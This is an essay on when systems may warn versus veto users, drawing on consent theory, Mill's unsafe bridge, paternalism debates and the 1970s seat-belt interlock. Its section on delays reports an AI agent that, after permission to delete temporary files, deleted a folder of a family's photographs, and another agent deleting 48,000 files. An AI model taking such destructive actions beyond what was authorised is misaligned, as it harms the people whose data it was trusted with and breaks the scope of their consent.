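# Warnings and vetoes in human-AI interaction: how far consent decides between them

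## Warning, vetoing and refusing: what the terms mean

When a computer system detects that its user is about to do something dangerous, it can warn them or stop them. Cars, hospital software, aircraft, banks and web browsers do one or the other, and some do both. A long-standing argument in moral philosophy separates the two by consent. Nobody needs permission to warn a competent adult about a risk that falls on that adult alone. Stopping the same person without their agreement is paternalism, which means interfering with someone for their own good without their consent. The argument depends on the words "stopping", "agreement" and "competence", which people use loosely, so this section defines them.

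### From silence to takeover

Suppose a woman tells her computer to delete a folder containing the only copy of fifteen years of family photographs. The software could respond in at least seven ways, which can be ranked roughly by how much control each takes from her.

| Response | With the folder of photographs | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The folder disappears. | Delete it |
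| Information | A line beside the delete button mentions that there is no backup. | Delete it, with no extra step |
| Confirmation | A prompt requires a second click. | Delete it, one click later |
| Delay | The command takes effect tomorrow. | Delete it, but not today |
| Third-party approval | The command waits until her husband agrees. | Delete it only if he agrees |
| Block | The command does not work on this folder. | Keep it |
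| Takeover | The software moves the folder to a locked archive. | Keep it, where the software put it |

A **warning** is a message about a risk that still lets the person go ahead easily. Information and confirmation both qualify. A **veto** is a block on an act that the person cannot lift alone at the time, and on this ladder it begins with third-party approval. An **override** is the act of setting aside a warning or a block, whether the person or a third party does it. Who holds the override matters more than how stern the message sounds. A red screen is a warning if the woman can clear it with one click, but a veto if only her husband can clear it.

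A delay is partly a veto and partly a warning. If an AI system makes a user wait a day before deleting a folder, it stops her from deleting it now but lets her delete it later. Whether she experiences this as a warning or a veto depends on why she wants the folder deleted. If she is freeing up disk space, waiting a day does her no harm. If she has to hand the laptop to a buyer this afternoon, the delay has the same effect as a veto. Overrides that take effort are also hard to classify. Typing the folder's name takes little effort, but an hour on hold to a helpline would make many people give up. A design that relies on their giving up works as a veto, even though anyone can technically get past it.

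A delay can also come after the act, as a period in which the person can undo it. Such a delay saved the family photographs of Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He had asked Claude Cowork, a desktop agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop. According to his account in The Indian Express's *'I nearly had a heart attack'*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, he granted it, and the agent then deleted a folder with all the pictures his wife had taken in 15 years. The files had bypassed the trash, but Apple's cloud storage kept them for 30 days, and he got them back. This kind of delay deprives nobody of anything, but it helps only if the person finds out in time. In Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos*, Davidov is glad that the agent reported the error at once, since otherwise the recovery period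 might have run out. People can seldom find out during the act itself. The agent in Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) grades disobedient machines by their autonomy. A support tool proposes a correction. A more autonomous agent ignores an unsafe command, as a guide dog does when it will not step into traffic. A still more autonomous one takes control for a while, as the dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. These grades don't measure how much choice the person keeps. Grammar checkers, as Mirsky notes, now often change people's words without asking, but the writer still decides whether to keep the change. This is technically a takeover, but it leaves the writer freer than a locked folder would.

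Safety engineers rank these responses by how well they prevent injury. Laughery (2020), in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, puts warnings third, after designing the hazard out and guarding against it, because people may miss a warning, misunderstand it, or understand it and carry on. One of his examples of a guard is the doctor's prescription, which is a veto because the patient needs a third party's approval to get the medicine. But warnings also exist so that people can make informed decisions, as Smith points out in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*. If a woman reads that there is no backup and deletes the folder anyway, the warning has failed to prevent the loss, but it may have informed her decision perfectly well.

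### Refusing to help

A **refusal** is declining to help with an act while leaving the person free to do it by other means. If the woman asks an AI assistant to delete the folder and the assistant declines, she can still drag it to the trash herself. If the operating system locked the folder so that she couldn't, that would be a veto, because it would take away an option she had. Whether a refusal wrongs her is a separate moral question.

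*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) uses one word, non-compliance, for any deliberate failure to carry out a command. Its examples show why it helps to distinguish refusals from vetoes. A household robot will not fetch its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. This is a refusal, because the owner can still walk to the fridge; if the robot had locked the fridge, it would be a veto. A robot taxi will not make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to reach a hospital. The passenger can get out and walk, but that is a poor alternative in the circumstances. A refusal becomes more like a veto as the person has fewer alternatives. Mirsky's guide dog, standing still at the kerb, is only declining to lead, but its handler may have no other safe way across.

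### What makes consent valid

**Valid consent** is agreement that is informed, voluntary and given by someone competent to give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a certain thing under a certain description. For example, a man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has agreed only to that examination. Davidov likewise agreed only to the deletion of temporary files. In a message that Landymore reproduces in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent attributed the loss to a script that ran a removal command on a folder it treated as empty, which nobody had agreed to. The IEEE Computer Society's summary of *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* also ties consent to a clearly defined action, and adds that the unpredictability of AI systems makes it hard to tell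 users what they are agreeing to.

Informing someone takes more than disclosing facts to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a medical consent form that lists every serious risk can grow so long that patients no longer understand it. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must mention: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent. People who write software prompts usually have to use the reasonable-person standard because they have never met the user.

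Consent is voluntary if nobody has coerced the person giving it. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, doubts that much consent in computing meets even this standard. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) describes the usual practice as notice and choice, in which the company discloses what it will do and the user clicks to accept. He argues that users accept whatever terms they are shown because the terms are complicated and not negotiable.

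**Competence**, which medical and legal writers often call capacity, is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out one widely known test. It presumes that people are competent until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone does not establish that they lack capacity. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* explain that the test applies to a specific decision at a specific time, so someone may lack capacity temporarily, or for one matter and not another.

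Capacity should be judged for a particular decision at a particular time, because some decisions demand more understanding than others and the same person's capacity varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of patients whose medicine makes them drowsy or confused, but who may be perfectly capable between doses. Declaring them incapable in general would take away decisions they can make. So a diagnosis, or a test that somebody failed last spring, cannot by itself justify blocking that person today.

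Whether the required level of competence should rise with the danger is still in dispute. If it should, a patient could be competent to accept a life-saving treatment but not to refuse it, because a mistaken refusal would be much worse. Critics find it odd that a mental ability should vary with outside circumstances. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten, whether breakfast or a place at chef school depends on it. The dispute also matters outside hospitals, because if the required level rises with the danger, a system will class people as incompetent most often in the situations where its designers most want to block them.

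### What a machine can observe

Singh's paper has a longer list of conditions for consent, meant for dealings between people and autonomous systems. He sorts the nine conditions into three groups borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective group requires that the consent be visible (the person communicates it), free from coercion, and based on true and complete beliefs. The subjective group requires that the person be mentally fit, intend to consent, and pay attention. The practical group requires that the person meet statutory conditions such as age, not be in the other party's power, and not be deceived by that party.

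The woman's computer can check a few of these. It records her click and has her date of birth, if she entered a true one. Its manufacturer can make sure that the prompt is not misleading. But the computer cannot reliably tell that her husband is standing over her, that she has mistaken this folder for a duplicate, or that she clicked before reading. In a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Singh accepts that a system cannot measure some of the criteria with a sensor or ask about them directly, and would need an extensive dialogue with the user to assess them. Language models can now hold such a dialogue, but it would still take the user time, and a long interview before every deletion is in effect a burdensome override.

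Ordinary judgement may require less for valid consent than Singh does. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2021) examined how people judge consent to sex, medical procedures and police entry. Participants were less likely to call consent valid when the person lacked the capacity to decide autonomously, but not when the person had that capacity and failed to use it. By that standard, the woman who clicks without reading has consented. She has not by Singh's attention criterion, under which many confirmation prompts fail to obtain consent.

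### Whose risk, and how often the alarm is right

A **self-regarding risk** falls only, or almost only, on the person who takes it. Davidov's risk was not self-regarding, because the photographs were his wife's. Mint quotes a commenter who asked whether he had checked with her first. Even if he had carefully read a flawless prompt, he would have been answering a question that his wife should have answered.

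Slavkovik and colleagues base their rules for overrides on this difference. A user may override a machine's objection when the danger is to the user alone, but not when it is to others, such as workers near an industrial robot, because they cannot consent to the risk in the way the operator can. The researchers depart from this rule when they discuss a robot guide dog whose blind owner orders it forward as a driver runs a red light. They say the owner should have no choice, although the danger is to the owner. The most likely way to reconcile the two positions is that the owner does not know about the car. The scheme also lets users override objections to illegal acts once they accept liability. This is harder to defend, because accepting liability settles who pays afterwards, but bystanders still have not consented to the risk.

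All of this assumes that the system is right about the danger, and often it is not. A **false alarm** is a warning or veto triggered by a sound act. Its message may still be accurate. If the woman wants the photographs gone, the warning "no backup exists" is a false alarm even though it is true. The **positive predictive value** of a system is the share of its alarms that are correct, and it can be low even for a good detector when mistakes are rare. Suppose one deletion in a thousand is a mistake, and the software catches every mistake but also reacts to one sound deletion in a hundred. Out of a thousand deletions, it will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. If the software only warns, each false alarm requires an extra click and leaves the recipient less attentive to the next warning, whereas vetoes would block ten sound deletions to prevent one mistake.

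Wherever a system can interfere, we need to ask who bears the risk, what that person has consented to and under what description, and who judges their competence. The risk may fall on the person acting or on somebody else whom no prompt will reach. Competence is the most difficult question for a machine, because a machine mostly has behaviour to go on, and the UK Parliament barred findings of incapacity that rest merely on age, appearance, or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

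## The walker at the unsafe bridge: the argument from consent

The argument that others may warn a competent adult but not stop them goes back to a few sentences in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* quotes his statement that the person's "own good, either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. Chapter 5 applies this rule to practical questions, including what to do about a man walking towards an unsafe bridge.

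### What Mill wrote

Mill introduces the bridge while discussing restrictions on the sale of poisons, where he asks how far the authorities may go to prevent accidents. If a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a public officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back. Mill denies that this really infringes the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But when harm is possible and not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him but not stop him.

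An officer may use force only if someone has checked the bridge and found it unsafe, the man doesn't know this, and there is no time to warn him. An officer who has only heard a rumour about the timbers, or who has ten seconds to call out, should not grab him.

Mill also says that the duty to let the man go does not cover a child, a delirious person, or someone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A child may not understand the warning however clearly the officer gives it. But a man reading a letter as he walks would understand it if he noticed it, so his absorption seems to justify only a hand on the shoulder. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *Informed Consent and Competence*, separate the criteria for an autonomous person from the criteria for an autonomous action. The man with the letter is an autonomous person who is momentarily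 not acting autonomously.

Mill does not discuss a man who knows that the bridge is certain to collapse and wants to cross it anyway. Mill's reason for seizing a walker, that he does not want to fall, does not apply to this man. But when Mill argues for leaving people alone because only they can weigh the motive against the risk, he is discussing uncertain dangers.

Mill's remarks on poisons show where he would draw the line between a warning and a veto. He would let the law require a label, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the substance is poisonous. He would also let it require the seller to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which helps to detect murderers and hardly inconveniences anyone else. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make the poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate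 uses. A compulsory certificate makes the purchase depend on a third party's approval, so Mill starts to object when a rule creates a veto.

### How later writers changed the example

Philosophers still use Mill's bridge example, but seldom exactly as he described it. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Joel Feinberg quotes the lines about seizing the man, then adds that, for all the officer knows, the man may want to fall. Feinberg says the seizure was legitimate as a temporary measure, but if the man still wants to go on after a full warning, that is his business alone. This is a natural extension of Mill's view, but Mill wrote only of turning the man back and did not say that the officer must release him afterwards.

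In Gerald Dworkin's version of the example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the walker speaks only Japanese, so the obstacle to warning him is language rather than time. Bystanders who cannot explain the danger may hold him back to find out whether he knows about it, and if he knows and wants to die, they must let him go. A language barrier can last much longer than the few seconds in Mill's example, so the walker may have to wait until someone finds an interpreter. Dworkin's bystanders use force to find out what the walker knows, whereas Mill's officer uses it because he is already confident about what the walker wants.

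Michael Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) omits the shortage of time and the language barrier, and lets others interfere if they have reason to believe that the walker is unaware of the damage. Cholbi's general definition still restricts the interference to what is necessary to find out whether she is acting knowingly, but a reader who remembers only the example could easily miss that. Allowing force on suspicion of ignorance, rather than only when a warning is impossible, would extend the permission from a few emergencies to a large part of ordinary life, because people are ignorant of something about most of the risks they take.

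### The argument in steps

Applied to the walker, the argument for the consent-based distinction between warnings and vetoes runs as follows.

1. If a competent adult makes an informed and voluntary decision to run a self-regarding risk, nobody may take that decision away without the adult's consent.
2. A veto takes the decision away.
3. A warning does not take the decision away, and does not wrong the person in any other way.
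4. The walker is a competent adult who is making an informed and voluntary decision to run a self-regarding risk.

Therefore others may warn the walker without his consent, but they may veto his crossing only with it.

| Feature of the case | Premise in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The walker is a child, or delirious | 4 | He is not competent. |
| He is absorbed in a letter | 4 | He has not noticed the risk, so he has not decided to run it. |
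| There is no time to warn him, or someone has lied to him about the bridge | 4 | He is not informed. |
| A boat is passing underneath | 4 | The risk is not his alone. |
| He agreed yesterday that others should hold him back | None, if the agreement still binds him | He has given the consent that premise 1 asks for. |
| He knows the facts and chooses foolishly | 1 | Hard paternalists deny that the decision is his to make. |
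| The warning exaggerates the danger | 3 | It may wrong him although he can still cross. |

Mill's own exceptions all affect premise 4. They concern whether this particular walker meets the rule's conditions, and leave the rule itself intact. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disputed how many cases those conditions can settle and whether the rule is right at all.

### When a choice is really the person's own

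Soft paternalism is the view that others may interfere with a person's choice for that person's own good only when the choice is not, or may not be, informed and voluntary. Feinberg, its best-known defender, treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure. Misinformation, alcohol, excitement, compulsion and immaturity each make it less so. At the bottom of the scale is a man who sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is salt. He has not chosen to eat arsenic, so stopping him protects him from something as foreign to him as another person's choice would be.

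Some acts are so odd that anyone may presume they are not voluntary. If a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe, Feinberg would let the policeman use force to stop him. But the presumption must be open to rebuttal. The man may go before a tribunal, which judges only whether the decision is really his, not whether it is wise. If the evidence establishes that he is calm, competent and free, he may have his axe back. The stronger the presumption, the stricter the standard of evidence for rebutting it.

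Feinberg then imagines a patient asking a doctor for a harmful drug, and considers three replies to the doctor's objection. If the patient denies that the drug is harmful, he is wrong about a medical fact, and in taking the drug he would be doing something he has not chosen to do, so the state may back the doctor. If he says that he wants the harm, the state may presume that something is wrong with him until a panel finds otherwise. If he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, the state has no right to overrule his philosophy of life. Feinberg makes an exception to this last answer for a drug that would give an hour of mild euphoria and then a violently painful death, because taking so unreasonable a risk would itself suggest that the choice was not voluntary.

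In his later book *Harm to Self*, Feinberg turned this into a general rule that the riskier the act and the less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. A choice to walk on thin ice can be less voluntary over a shallow pond than over a deep lake. Once a choice is voluntary enough, however, the size of the harm no longer matters. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) attributes to Feinberg the view that personal sovereignty is all or nothing, so even a little coercion to prevent a large harm is illegitimate.

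This combination is less stable than it looks, because the danger is supposed to have no weight against a voluntary choice but helps decide whether the choice is voluntary. With the drug that kills after an hour, nearly all the evidence that the patient is not choosing voluntarily is that he wants something most people would think insane. A tribunal could believe it was examining his state of mind when it was reacting to his preferences. Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism*, calls Feinberg's position a very severe hedging of the absolute ban that Mill intended. In *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), Russ Shafer-Landau praises Feinberg's case as the most thorough that any liberal philosopher has made, but says that it once convinced him and that he is now less sure.

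Feinberg's best defense against the charge is that the man with the axe gets a hearing, which he can win. Without that hearing, a presumption against him is a veto.

### Stopping people who know what they are doing

Dworkin offers a different way to reconcile interference with respect for the person, by appealing to what everyone would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. For example, people know that they are prone to depression, so they might all accept a short-term intervention against suicide that gave others time to find out whether depression was the cause.

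That is a good reason for a policy, but it does not establish the consent in premise 1. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, points out that hypothetical consent is not consent in the strict sense. If the walker shouts "let go of me", he is refusing, even if he would have agreed to a firm grip had he been better informed. His hypothetical agreement may still show that the grip was sensible.

Hard paternalists accept this but hold that stopping someone is sometimes legitimate even when the choice is informed and voluntary. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, defends laws that would ban cigarettes and trans fats and limit how much debt people can take on. She begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Conly would tell him, and if he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away. She says that most people would agree and that essentially the same situation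 is common.

The antifreeze case cannot support the argument by itself. Soft paternalism also permits pulling the man's arm away, because the man has his facts wrong, just like Feinberg's patient who denies that the drug is harmful. But the case does show that someone can hear every word of a warning and still not be informed.

Conly's more serious argument concerns people who accept the facts. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked, after decades of public education, and she thought it a good bet that most of them wished they did not. She also describes people who know the risk of riding without a helmet but do not vividly imagine life after a head injury. They "sort of know" the risk, and she thinks most of us are in that condition most of the time. A soft paternalist must leave the smokers alone if being informed requires only having been told the facts. But if it requires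 fully appreciating them, hardly anyone is informed, and soft paternalism permits nearly everything that hard paternalism does. Since there is no neutral definition between these two, Conly proposes dropping the question and asking whether the benefits of an interference outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people it restricts.

Conly presses the same point about methods. A tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable stops poor smokers from smoking, so she asks why a tax is acceptable if a ban is not. Mill wrote a century and a half earlier that every increase in price is a prohibition for people who cannot pay it, and that a tax meant only to discourage drinking would be justifiable only if a ban were. He accepted taxes on drink because the state needed the revenue. Both agree that a price increase can amount to a prohibition, but Mill takes this as a reason to distrust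 taxes meant to deter, while Conly uses it to defend bans.

Two cases can differ even if no sharp boundary separates them. A woman who has read the inspection report and crosses to reach her injured brother is better informed than a man who has noticed nothing, even if no one can say exactly where between them ignorance ends. The cost-benefit test also has a boundary problem. Feinberg says that whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on how much the goal matters to the person taking it, and that this intimately personal factor is what makes reasonableness so hard for an outsider to judge. Conly answers that she wants to help people reach goals they already have. That is a fair answer for smokers who long to stop, but a ban also applies to smokers who don't want to stop, and her answer fails for them.

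Thaddeus Pope complains that some theories of hard paternalism claim not to rest on good consequences when nothing else supports them. Conly openly relies on consequences. She argues for laws that an elected government passes and can repeal, not for individuals restraining each other, which she thinks would be chaotic and inefficient. Anyone who uses her argument to defend a private veto, which nobody voted for, needs an additional reason.

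### Why persuasion and consent are different

If premise 1 survives, we still need to explain why consent and persuasion should make such a difference, when the officer may have the same aim and the same low opinion of the walker in every case. Cholbi's explanation is that paternalism is wrong because one person substitutes their judgement for another's, believing their own is better. (This leaves open whether a machine, which may have no such belief, can be paternalistic at all.) An officer who gives the walker a reason to turn back does not substitute his judgement for the walker's, because he gives the walker a chance to weigh the reason and show that he can. Nor does an officer who holds the walker with his agreement, because the walker has used his own judgement to authorise the grip. Grill adds that the agreement must be genuine, and suggests judging its voluntariness by the same standard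 as that of any other act, so that a drunk man's consent to being locked in is no more voluntary than his decision to cross.

Cholbi then ranks paternalistic acts by the mental power they interfere with. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult son from drinking. She might hide the existence and appeal of alcohol so thoroughly that drinking never occurs to him. She might exaggerate its dangers so that he considers drinking and decides against it. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she might conceal a friend's invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks concealing the invitation is the mildest form of paternalism, because it serves a goal the son chose for himself. Exaggerating the dangers is worse, because it tampers with how he chooses his goals, and hiding alcohol's existence and appeal is the worst.

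The ranking raises a problem for premise 3. If Cholbi is right, a lie that frightens someone out of a plan can be more paternalistic than a barrier that helps them keep to it. He does not claim that the more paternalistic act is always worse overall. Tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be a greater wrong than lying to her about how it tastes, because tying people up is objectionable for other reasons too. But a scale that runs from gentle warnings to severe vetoes measures how many options a person keeps, not how far others have interfered with the person's judgement.

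### How competent the walker has to be

Faden and Beauchamp describe judgements of competence as a gatekeeper, because these judgements identify whose consent it is appropriate to seek. If the test is too strict, very few people will have the right to take their own risks. On one view, the threshold is fixed, whatever is at stake. Buchanan and Brock (1986), in *Deciding for Others*, instead defend a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the expected harm of the patient's choice.

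Their reason is that an assessor can err by overruling someone who is able to decide or by abandoning someone who is not. Some simple algebra, which is not theirs, illustrates how the scale works. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is unable to make the decision, *W* the wrong of overruling her if she is able, and *H* the harm she will suffer if she is unable and nobody steps in. The expected harm of not stepping in exceeds the expected wrong of overruling her when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *H*). If the harm and the wrong are equally serious, *p* must be above 50% to favor overruling her. If the harm is nine times as serious, *p* only has to be above 10%.

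Critics object that this lets an assessor overrule any choice he dislikes, because he is the one who estimates *H*. A doctor who fears death above everything will see enormous harm in a patient's refusal of chemotherapy, set a higher standard of competence for it, and find that she falls short. If she had agreed to the treatment, he would hardly have examined her. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, count two decisions as being of the same kind if the same understanding equips a person to make either. This principle makes a higher standard for refusal hard to defend. Accepting an operation and refusing it draw on the same facts about the operation, so a woman who grasps those facts is competent to do either. A doctor who overrides her refusal should admit that he is overriding a competent patient.

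Buchanan and Brock can reply that their test concerns how the patient reached her decision, not what she decided. The assessor has to find a fault in her understanding or reasoning, and disagreeing with her choice doesn't count as finding one. People can also meet a high standard. A Jehovah's Witness who has held the same belief for thirty years and can explain precisely what will happen without a transfusion may meet the strictest standard a hospital can reasonably set, and the hospital must then accept the refusal. This limits the abuse but doesn't remove it, because almost anyone's reasoning has a fault somewhere, and an assessor who searches harder will find more.

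Feinberg's tribunal and the algebra above already contain a better version of the scale. The ability a decision requires can stay fixed as the stakes rise, while the assessor needs stronger evidence that the patient has it, just as people check a parachute more carefully than an umbrella. This avoids the odd conclusion that a woman becomes less competent as the river gets deeper. It also keeps risk separate from difficulty, which discussions of medicine often confuse because dangerous treatments tend to be complicated. The bridge is dangerous, but even a person of very modest abilities can understand that it may fall down.

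Drawing on the philosopher Ian Carter, Cholbi argues that respecting people means not inspecting how well their minds work, so long as they meet a minimum. This favours a fixed threshold and a light examination. The argument is persuasive for everyday risks, but much less so when the person may be dead in a minute. Yet a higher standard of evidence is fair only if the person has some way to provide that evidence. The patient can talk to her doctor and the man with the axe has his tribunal, but a walker at a locked, unattended gate has nobody to give evidence to.

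### When a warning does wrong

Mill hardly argues for Premise 3, which looks the safest of the four. People sometimes prefer ignorance, as when a patient asks not to hear how long she has to live, and often they already know what they are being warned about, even if an ignorant buyer cannot wish not to know that a bottle contains poison. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can itself be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the person's judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is the person's own to decide. If a structural engineer has come to survey the bridge and a passer-by explains to her at length that old timber rots, what he says is true and she can still cross, but he has treated her as if she could not be left to think for herself.

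Cholbi accepts Tsai's point and adds that timing matters. Someone who floods a person with relevant facts while hurrying them to decide takes away their means of weighing those facts. A bridge keeper could do this by reading out a forty-page inspection report and announcing that the gate will close in two minutes.

Accounts differ on what is wrong here. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's article, agrees that rational persuasion and respect need not go together, and locates the wrong in acting contrary to the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if such persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is so in an epistemic sense, as an interference with someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. The difference matters in practice, because if the wrong lies in acting against the engineer's will, she can settle the matter by saying "I know, thank you". The passer-by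 did not need her permission for the first warning, having no way to know that she was an expert, but does need it for the fifth.

Warnings that aim to frighten raise a different problem. Dworkin notes that Cass Sunstein, who helped to found the theory of nudges (ways of steering people's choices without removing any option), counts both warnings and subliminal messages as nudges. The two affect a person's judgement very differently, and a frightening sign can come close to either. Suppose the bridge has a one in a thousand chance of failing under a walker. A sign with that figure informs people. A photograph of a man who drowned there may also inform them, if Conly is right that people often fail to appreciate a risk until they can picture it, but it will probably leave many of them overestimating the risk. A sign that reads "this bridge will collapse" is false, and a walker who believes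 it will turn back because of a mistake.

That last sign fails Feinberg's own standard, because misinformation makes a choice less than voluntary, whether the choice is careful or reckless. The walker who turns back is still able to cross but has lost the chance to decide on the facts, which the warning was supposed to protect. Premise 3 should therefore say that a warning requires no prior consent if its wording and the impression it gives are both accurate, and if the person has not already heard it and asked to be left alone.

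## Cars that will not start: seat belts, alcohol and speed

From August 1973 until early 1975, most new cars in the United States had a seat-belt interlock, which stopped anyone who tried to start the engine without wearing a seat belt. Unlike an officer at a bridge who stops one man once, after looking at him, the interlock did this every time, whatever the person's reasons. It is a good test of the argument from consent because riding unbelted mostly endangers the person who does it, and because cars of the two previous model years gave only a warning about the same risk.

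### The interlock and the buzzer

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars, wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. Meanwhile, it tried to get people to wear seat belts. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), from January 1972 NHTSA accepted a warning light and buzzer in place of automatic protection. These stayed on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted and the car was in gear. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or knotting it so that it could not retract.

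The interlock was meant to defeat both tricks. A seat sensor detected when somebody sat down, and a logic circuit checked that the person then pulled out or buckled the belt. If the order was wrong, the starter motor would not turn.

NHTSA had hardly tested the interlock. The Transportation Research Board found only one study the agency had funded beforehand, on rental cars. Renters wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no device, about half of trips in cars with buzzers, and 56% of trips in cars with the interlock, which was not significantly better than the buzzers. But people seldom tamper with rental cars, so the study gave little evidence of whether they would tamper with their own.

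The gap was much wider in ordinary traffic. Robertson's *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (1975) compared drivers at 138 sites in and around six US cities. The Transportation Research Board gives the results.

| Model year | Device | Drivers wearing any belt |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | None | 23% |
| 1972 | Buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973 | Buzzer and light | 28% |
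| 1974 | Interlock | 59% |

The warning had almost no effect, and belt use in the cars with the veto was about twice as high. In a larger survey for NHTSA, *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) sent observers to street intersections in 19 metropolitan areas and checked the cars' model years against state records. The share of front-seat occupants of 1974 cars wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% by October. In 1973 cars, it never rose above 6%.

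That last comparison overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a better belt, with the shoulder strap permanently attached to the lap strap. Many people in 1973 cars fastened only the lap belt. Use of any belt was 49 percentage points higher in the 1974 cars than in the 1973 cars in February, and 23 points higher in October. The gap later narrowed further. A subsequent survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2% of people in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 models, which had no interlock.

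### Pulling the plug

Westefeld and Phillips also telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third said someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% said they fooled it, for example by hooking the belt to the door handle or starting the engine without sitting down. Merit Enterprises sold a $4.98 gadget for overriding it. Its advertisement, which NHTSA has put online, was aimed at drivers who thought they, not Congress, should decide whether to buckle up.

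Federal rules did not stop owners from disconnecting the interlock. In a letter of February 1974, NHTSA (1974) explained that dealers could not disconnect one as part of a sale, and that a wider ban the agency supported would not apply to owners. Whether the interlock was a veto therefore depended on the driver. For drivers who knew about the plug, it was a warning with a laborious override, because they could permanently remove the block on their own. Drivers who didn't know about the plug needed help to drive unbelted. In the survey, 24% of men but only 5% of women said they had disabled the interlock themselves. Women whose cars had a disabled interlock mostly said a relative or someone else had done it, so many of them had needed a third party to regain the choice of driving unbelted.

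Only about one in nine of the drivers who disabled or fooled the interlock said they opposed it on principle. About a quarter mentioned inconvenience, and as many mentioned physical discomfort. Drivers who had no complaints about the belt's comfort reported wearing both straps about 72% of the time, compared with 7% for those with three or more complaints. People who dislike belts may complain more, so this doesn't prove that discomfort was the cause. But it suggests that many drivers who seemed to have chosen to run a risk were just annoyed by a strap that rubbed the neck. A more comfortable belt would have changed those drivers' decisions without overruling them.

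The interlock also blocked many safe acts, such as warming up the engine, working on it or moving the car a few feet in the driveway. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting until someone fastened that seat's belt. In addition, 19% of drivers reported a fault in the device, and 9% said that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, which could leave them stranded in a way that a faulty warning buzzer would not.

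The veto was also weakest among the people who drove most, whom it could have helped most. Among people who drove at least 20,000 miles a year, 43% said that someone had disabled the interlock, compared with 28% of those who drove under 10,000. Still, the interlock changed some habits. Of the drivers who seldom or never wore a belt in an older car, 52% said they wore one in the 1974 car.

### Congress removes the veto and shortens the warning

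Many motorists complained to Congress. According to TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags*, their mail so impressed House members that they voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. The repeal became law in October 1974 as *Public Law 93-492*, which forbids NHTSA to require a belt interlock or to accept one as a way of meeting a safety standard. It also lets a dealer disconnect one at the first buyer's request.

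In *Statement by the President* (1974), President Gerald Ford explained why he signed the law. He called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual", and a few lines later urged all Americans to buckle up. This is almost exactly the consent-based distinction, since Ford advised people to wear seat belts but objected to forcing them.

The same law also banned continuous buzzers, which went further than Ford's argument required. NHTSA's new standard called for a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The ban is partly defensible, because once a driver has heard the buzzer and decided to ignore it, like the engineer at the bridge after the first warning, more noise pressures her to give in without adding any information. But the Transportation Research Board could find no evidence for the eight-second figure, and the short chime made little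 difference in a test at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of renters whose cars had it wore both belts, against 12.8% of renters whose cars had no reminder.

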